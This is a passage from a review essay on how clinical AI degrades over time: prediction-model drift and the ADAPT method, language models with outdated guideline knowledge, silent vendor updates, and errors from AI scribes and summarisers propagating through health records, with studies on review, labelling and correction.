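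Guo and colleagues also cite Epic's original sepsis model as a warning about deployed systems. Epic developed it on data from 2013–2015, and it gave many false alarms at Michigan Medicine in 2018–2019. But Michigan's patients and practices may have differed from those in the training data, so drift is only one possible cause.

The published evaluations of Curiosity do not show how well its accuracy holds up as medicine and coding change. Waxler and colleagues split patients at random between training and testing, and left tests on later years to future work. Nagarathnam and colleagues also split the data by patient for the newer version, and their tests of predicted deaths start from visits in 2022 and 2023, within the period covered by the training data, which run to April 2025. The developers record the year a patient's history starts in five-year steps to help the model generalise to future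 dates, and they call for local calibration and prospective studies in new periods. If Epic adds this version to its record software in March 2027, the newest training data will be nearly two years old.

### How fast models aged in the ADAPT study

In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), Xiong, Guo and colleagues measured how models age over a longer series of years. They predicted suicide attempts within a year among patients with a mental-health diagnosis, using Mass General Brigham records that begin in 2005. They then tested the same models at Duke University's health system. The models are logistic regressions with 103 medical features, plus age, sex and race, so the results apply only indirectly to event models.

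For each test year, they compared a new model with one trained Δ years earlier:

ageing(Δ) = average of (AUROC new − AUROC old) ÷ (AUROC new − 0.5)

If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the loss is 10% of the new model's advantage over guessing (0.03 ÷ 0.30).

Their method, ADAPT, tries to prepare a model for drift in three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to the current year.
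2. Mix the models' coefficients in different proportions, and keep the mixtures that still predict well for current patients. These represent plausible futures.
3. Choose the coefficients that give the smallest error in the worst of these futures.

The table compares ADAPT with four alternatives at Mass General Brigham. TransGLM uses information from similar past years. Maximin is optimized for the worst case across all years, with no check on which mixtures of years still fit current patients.

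| Method | AUROC in the training year | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Current year only | 0.763 | – | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin's accuracy falls the least over eight years, but mostly because it starts lower. At these average rates, an ADAPT model would score about 0.79 after eight years, still better than a new Maximin model.

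ADAPT also stayed accurate at Duke, where it lost 2.6% after two years, while the model trained only on the current year lost 11.5%. TransGLM lost 24.8% after eight years. The change to ICD-10 had little effect on ADAPT. On 2020 patients, the version trained for 2016 scored 0.869 and the version trained for 2015 scored 0.863. The features group related ICD codes into shared categories, which probably helped.

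ADAPT assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an event such as a new pandemic would need other methods. They evaluated the models only by AUROC, so their results don't show whether the probabilities stayed accurate. They suggest applying the method to the last layers of a neural network, which could make it usable with event models, but they haven't tested this.

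### Outdated knowledge in general language models

A general language model may read the name of a new drug in a patient's chart without having learned when doctors should prescribe it. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models predict text less well the further its date is from their training year, especially when the text is newer. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on 512 questions for which the medical consensus had changed, and all eight models relied on outdated knowledge.

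Guan and colleagues wrote 721 questions based on differences between old and new guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Models' accuracy declined gradually on newer guidelines, with no sharp drop where their training data ended. The researchers think this is because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. Search tools helped to a limited extent and sometimes lowered accuracy.

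The models' accuracy in recalling older guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. This is a problem for long records, because a fair review of a patient's treatment in 2019 has to use the guidelines in force that year.

Models don't always apply a new guideline fully, even when they are given it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the 1,709 changes and gave a clinically correct recommendation for 91.6%, but included all of the revised guidance for only 77.9%. Missing details can matter, for example if the model leaves out who is eligible for a drug. In a sample of answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, clinicians judged 61 of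 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect.

### When the vendor changes the model

A vendor can also replace the model a hospital uses over the internet without the hospital requesting it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers in *Silent Updates*. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document how customers can stay on a fixed one. None publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in use is the one the provider evaluated. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" without changing the name.

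Model updates can improve performance. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* found that GPT-4's score on multiple-choice questions for the British medical licensing exam rose from 88.0% in June 2023 to 93.7% in December 2024. But a hospital can't assume that updates will improve performance on its own task. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* tested GPT-4 on the same clinical task in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. Its sensitivity, specificity and agreement with the reference answers all differed significantly between the three dates.

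Overall scores can hide changes in individual answers. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* asked ChatGPT-4 the same 51 yes-or-no questions three times. The model got 47 right on the first day, 46 after 15 days and 50 after 180 days. The total fell by one between the first two rounds, but three answers changed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently even without an update.

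*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for such changes:

D = share of test cases in which the new version's outcome differs from the old version's

For the three changed answers, D is 3/51, or 5.9%. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. In its examples, an outcome is a type of response, such as answering or declining, so a hospital would also need to check whether the content of the response is correct. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that hospitals and other users need a rule for what to do when an update changes too much.

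### Recalibration, continued pretraining and monitoring

Recalibration is the simplest remedy, since it needs only recent predictions and outcomes, and it works well when predicted risks have become too high or too low overall. However, recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, so it can't make a model account for a new drug. It also requires observed outcomes, so a hospital recalibrating five-year risks in 2026 needs predictions from 2021, and treatment may have changed since then. For a model like Curiosity, recalibration corrects the predicted risk of one outcome over one period but doesn't change the simulated events.

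Continued pretraining updates the whole network using recent records. The model can then learn new relationships between treatments and outcomes, although developers may have to add tokens for new codes. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* presents continued pretraining as a way for hospitals to adapt a shared model without training one from scratch. That study adapted a model to new hospitals, so it provides only indirect evidence about adapting to new years. Any classifier fitted to the old model's summaries would need refitting. Recent records may also already reflect care that changed in response to the model's predictions.

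Monitoring shows when either remedy is needed. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked three models from 2014 to 2023 that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, and recalibrated each model when its calibration drifted. The death model needed two updates, the readmission model six and the pneumonia model four. The updates kept calibration stable for the death and pneumonia models but didn't restore their accuracy. They restored both calibration and accuracy for the readmission model. Eight of the 12 updates came in 2014 and 2020, and none came after 2020. Updating the models yearly would have meant many unnecessary updates and still been too slow in 2020, when two of the models needed two updates each.

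Frequent checks work best for common outcomes. If 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 20% and the true odds have halved, about 111 will have the outcome instead of 200, a clear sign of drift. With 50 patients, the counts would be about six instead of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. Hospitals can detect some problems sooner by monitoring the model's inputs. After a change like the one in 2008, a sudden rise in unknown variable names would be visible on the first day, long before enough patients had died or gone home to show a change in accuracy.

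## When AI-written errors enter the record and are read again

AI tools now write part of the record that later models read. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, the doctor signs it, and the hospital stores it in the chart. Months later, a summariser or chatbot reads the note as fact, and its summary may go into the chart too. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, point out that scribes affect what other AI tools read. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should therefore follow errors after the doctor signs, through later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries.

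Suppose Joan tells a new doctor in 2026 that she had a heart attack "a few years back", and the AI scribe writes "heart attack in 2023". The other hospital's letter dates it to February 2019. A summariser that relies on the newest note reports 2023, and the doctor pastes the summary into a referral. Three documents now give 2023, all because of one guess by the scribe. This resembles a rollout, in which a model's output becomes its later input, but here people also act on the text and can correct it.

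### Copied errors before AI

Long before AI scribes, doctors were spreading errors by copy-forward, which means pasting text from an earlier note into a new one. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million notes on about two million patients at Penn Medicine. It counted a word as a duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's notes. Duplicates made up 50.1% of all the text, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Nearly half of the duplicate text came from another author. The method misses paraphrases, so the real share is probably higher.

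Copied text often goes out of date. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) checked the copied parts of 173 intensive-care notes from 2022 against orders, drug records and test reports. It found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Of these errors, 61% were omissions, 28% were statements that conflicted with what staff had done, and 11% were errors of time. In one error of time, the note still described a patient's blood oxygen as improving and a heart drug as about to stop, although the oxygen level had since fallen and staff had restarted the drug. Only errors of time became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and the correlation was weak. The study had a single reviewer. It also didn't check the text that doctors typed themselves, so it can't show how much of the error rate comes from copying.

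There is less evidence of harm to patients. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) found that 66% to 90% of clinicians routinely copied text, but only two studies linked copying to clinical outcomes. One of these identified 190 diagnostic errors in 212,165 primary-care visits. Doctors had copied earlier notes in 14 of the 190 cases, and copying mistakes contributed to five of those 14, or 2.6% of all 190 errors. PSNet's *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* attributes more than 35% of the 190 errors to copying, but that percentage applies only to the 14 cases with copied notes.

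Individual cases can still be serious. Tsou and colleagues describe a patient whose admission note called for heparin to prevent blood clots. Nobody ordered it, but doctors copied the statement for five days, and the patient developed a clot in the lungs shortly after going home. For five and a half weeks, the notes of another patient, who was in a coma, gave the time since surgery as two days.

AI could make copied errors harder to trace. A pasted sentence keeps its wording, so a text search can find where it first appeared. An AI summariser rewords the sentence each time, and a reader may mistake several versions of one error for independent confirmation. AI scribes can also add new errors.

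### A census of errors by three AI scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, counted such errors in August 2026. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were simulated British and American ones, including 40 that the researchers wrote themselves, so there were no real patients. The count had three stages:

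1. Claude Opus 5 read each note in twelve separate passes. Eleven looked for one known kind of error each, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model kept the 5,898 that it rated as important enough.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. Where they disagreed, a third model decided.

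This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several findings can describe the same error, and the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. The table shows seven of the 17 groups they sorted the findings into.

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | The patient takes ibuprofen, but the note lists a blood-pressure drug |
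| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A man named John Smith becomes a 32-year-old woman |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, but the note has only the advice |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone call contains physical findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The patient still has to book the heart tracing |
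| Invented year | 21 | 2 | "Last December" becomes December 2025, which conflicts with the patient's stated age |

Under the researchers' clinical rubric, 476 of 617 findings were critical, meaning the error could plausibly change care or safety. This share is high partly because the earlier stages had removed most minor errors. Doctors who rated their own AI-drafted notes found fewer serious problems. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 5.3% of 356 drafts had an error that posed a serious risk if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

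The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. On a fifth of the notes, the strict procedure found errors in 27.8% of them. A more lenient instruction, to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, raised this to 96.5%. In blind checks, one doctor upheld 20 of 21 findings and another upheld all 12. But the two doctors also judged that all 13 candidate errors the models had rejected were real. The strict count may therefore be too low, or doctors may tend to agree with whatever a checker flags.

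Other features of the census could make the scribes look worse than they are in practice. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex. When invented identities and dates are excluded, 24.8% of notes had an error. Fox and colleagues also examined drafts that no doctor had edited, and they had no human-written notes for comparison. They sell evaluation tools but used none of their own products in the census.

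Reviewers may underestimate errors about time. The models rated only two of the 44 invented dates as highly important, while the clinical rubric graded 12 as critical. A scribe in a clinic has the date of the visit and can often work out correctly when "yesterday" was. But a wrong year can change the order of events in a long record, and it replaces the patient's vague wording, which would have made a later reader careful. Recording a planned test as done is also an error about time. A later model might treat Joan's planned heart tracing as done and look for a result that doesn't exist.

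### AI summaries and copied text of equal length

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested the next step, in which another model reads the AI-written text. The study, led from the Australian research agency CSIRO, used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, one per patient. A reader model received all the notes written before discharge and wrote the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers compared this section with the doctor's version.

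The first experiment added notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record. The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote some of these notes by summarising the earlier ones. In comparison records, the added notes had the same length and positions but contained text copied from earlier notes or general boilerplate. The table compares how the main reader, Gemma 4 26B, performed with AI summaries and with copied assessments and plans.

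| Change with AI summaries | 10% of record | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with doctor's version (ROUGE-L, points) | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Claims per summary | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Claims supported by doctor's version (points) | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Claims contradicted by doctor's version (points) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Accuracy rated by a language model (1 to 5) | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

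When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, word overlap fell for all seven readers, by 0.66 to 1.13 points. The effect is consistent but small, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same reader. Qwen did about as badly with its own notes as the main reader did.

In another version, Qwen reworded the copied notes without changing their content. Word overlap barely changed (by at most 0.07 points), so AI wording alone did little or no harm. The difference came from the summaries' content. Most of the extra claims were missing from the doctor's version but did not contradict it. Some may have been true but unnecessary, which is less serious than inventing facts.

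### Injected overcalls

The second experiment tested diagnostic overcall, an unsupported possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out. Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who keeps asking about a cancer recurrence, so the doctor writes that one is unlikely. An AI tool could misread this as a sign that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence.

For each test, the researchers chose a passage from a doctor's or nurse's note and a diagnosis that their search had not found in the patient's codes or notes. Qwen reworded the passage to make the control record, then added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as a possibility to make the altered record. The two records were otherwise identical. Diagnoses counted as "related" if they were at least twice as common among patients with the same main diagnosis as among patients overall, and "unrelated" if they were less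 than half as common.

An overcall counted as carried forward if the diagnosis appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the control record. The table gives the percentage of overcalls that each of the six readers in this experiment carried forward, and the accuracy of their summaries of the original records.

| Reader | Related (%) | Unrelated (%) | Rated accuracy (1 to 5) |
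|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2 | 23.9 | 2.72 |
| Gemma 4 26B (main reader) | 24.6 | 16.1 | 2.66 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2 | 6.0 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7 | 7.3 | 2.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2 | 6.5 | 2.48 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.92 |

The difference between related and unrelated diagnoses was not statistically significant for the main reader. Surprisingly, the two most accurate readers carried forward the most overcalls. One likely reason is that they are better at including what the notes contain, and the overcalls were in the notes. The diagnoses nearly always remained possibilities, perhaps partly because the instructions told readers to keep any uncertainty exactly as the notes expressed it. No reader stated the diagnosis as confirmed in more than 0.6% of the pairs.

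General quality scores did not detect the problem. Only two of 70 comparisons between summaries with and without an overcall showed a statistically clear change in score, about as many as chance would produce. A hospital that monitored only average quality would miss these errors.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automatic evaluator on 22. But he judged only 14 of the 24 injected diagnoses to be genuine overcalls. The others were often reasonable possibilities for the patient, partly because the researchers had relied on diagnosis codes to decide what was unsupported. Seven of those 14 carried forward, and he thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of pairs with and without carried-forward diagnoses, so seven out of 14 is not an estimate of the usual rate.

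The overcalls were also artificial. About 95% used the official title of a diagnosis code, which doctors rarely write out in full. Length mattered too, since the main reader carried forward 24.6% of the related overcalls but 10.2% when Nemotron wrote shorter ones. Overcalls from real scribes could spread more or less easily than these.

The study covers only one round of writing and reading. The AI summaries never drew on earlier AI summaries, and no model read the final output. After several rounds, a "possible" diagnosis might disappear, or a summariser might drop the word "possible" and make the diagnosis look confirmed. Testing this would require simulating repeated rounds, which Liu and colleagues suggest for future work.

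### How errors could accumulate

A simple model shows what repeated rounds might do. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented:

errors next visit = share kept × errors now + new errors

Suppose each visit adds 0.3 new errors on average, and 90% of existing errors remain from one visit to the next. In a record that starts with no errors, they accumulate as follows.

| Number of visits | 90% kept | 50% kept |
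|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 0.60 |

The total stops growing when the number of errors removed at each visit equals the number added. If k is the share kept and n the number of new errors, this happens at

E = n ÷ (1 − k)

If 90% of existing errors are kept, the limit is 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3 errors. If 50% are kept, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. At the 90% rate, a scribe that made half as many errors would lower the limit to 1.5. Keeping 80% of existing errors instead of 90% would do the same, so correcting modestly more old errors can help as much as using a much better scribe.

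Existing errors may also cause new ones. For example, a false diagnosis of diabetes could lead a summariser to describe an unrelated eye problem as a complication of diabetes. If every 20 existing errors produced one more at each visit, the 90% would effectively become 95%, and the limit would double to 6. If every 10 produced one more, the number of errors would grow without limit.

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI-written notes. The 24.6% in the CSIRO study is not the share kept, because the original overcall stays in the chart, where a later language model can find it even if one summary leaves it out. The mathematical model also treats all errors alike, although a wrong allergy matters far more than a wrong weekday.

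### Reviewing, labelling and correcting notes

Review by the doctor who signs the note is the main safeguard, and it can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. How carefully doctors review notes is less certain. In the pilot at Davis, they changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note and left 14.9% of notes unchanged.

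*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) examined 248 notes at a Melbourne hospital. Doctors added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted none. Most of their additions to the main sections covered information already in the transcript, so they were often filling in what the scribe had left out. But editing figures can't show how many errors remain, because a note may be left unchanged when it is accurate or when nobody read it closely enough to notice its errors.

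Automatic checkers could help before the doctor signs. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the census, Fox and colleagues tested language models that compare a note with its transcript. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with missing content. The best method for omissions caught 36.9% of the affected notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. One of the paper's prompts specifically directs the checker to look for durations the patient never gave and diagnoses the doctor was still evaluating, which are close to the invented dates and overcalls described above. The check works best at this stage because later readers usually have only the note, not the transcript.

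Labels could show readers which text came from an AI. Tsou and colleagues recommended making copied text easy to identify and its source easy to find. Epic's software already records whether a doctor typed, copied or imported each character. In Melbourne, each AI-generated note had a marker at the start and end, as the study's ethics approval required. However, a marker can get lost when someone copies only part of a note. The CSIRO study's reworded notes also suggest that AI authorship is a poor predictor of whether text will mislead a model. None of these studies tested whether labels reduce mistakes by doctors or models.

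A link to the source is probably more useful than a label because it lets the reader check the fact. In Joan's record, "2023" would link to a conversation in 2026 and "February 2019" to the letter from the hospital that treated her, so a doctor could see at once which date to trust. Andrew's evidence graph stores such links. For an overcall, the link would lead to a passage with no test or symptom to support the diagnosis. A link works only if its source still exists, so for scribe notes the hospital would have to keep the transcript or recording.

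Summarisers could also read the original notes and skip earlier AI summaries. This option has the most direct experimental support, because adding AI summaries to the original record lowered the main reader's word overlap by 0.46 to 0.97 points. The summaries drew only on notes already in the chart, so leaving them out should lose little information. But models often use long charts poorly, and sometimes a summary is the only practical input. Skipping AI-written scribe notes is also a bad option, because they may be the only written account of a visit.

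Correcting one note is often not enough to stop an error from spreading. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man with chest pain whose medical history listed "PE". The emergency doctor read this as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and ordered a scan. The man said he had never had a clot there. Nearly a decade earlier, "PE" had stood for "physical examination", and someone had probably pasted it into the wrong section. The doctor added a correction, but Hirschtick worries that later doctors will keep copying the older notes, since the clot appears in the record many times and the correction only once.

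Steinkamp and colleagues warn that copies can make an error impossible to correct. They propose a shared document that staff edit in place, with old versions kept in the background. Several hospitals have tried such systems, but they are not yet common. A correction to the shared document would reach everyone who reads it, though summaries already sent elsewhere would need correcting separately. Banning copy and paste is less promising, because doctors copy text largely to keep important facts visible.

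### Using AI to find old errors

The same tools could also make records more accurate. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that burnout and overload cause errors in human notes that scribes may help to prevent. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes, but also in 20% of doctors' notes on the same visits.

AI can check more text than doctors have time to read. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. In another, by a different vendor, an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. Some of that gap may be false alarms, but the clinicians probably missed some errors.

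These results mostly concern new text. Old errors are harder to find if the checker treats the existing record as correct. In the "PE" case, a checker that compared a new note with the chart would have found years of apparent support for the clot. A better checker would trace the diagnosis to its first mention and look for a scan or a prescription for blood thinners. A language model could do this in minutes. In the stock model, even a modest rise in the share of errors removed makes a large difference.

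But some errors can't be found from the chart alone. The emergency doctor searched the old notes only after the patient denied having had a clot. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients who could read their own notes. One in five who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of these patients considered it serious. A model that finds two dates for Joan's heart attack could show her both, so she can say which is right before it writes another summary.
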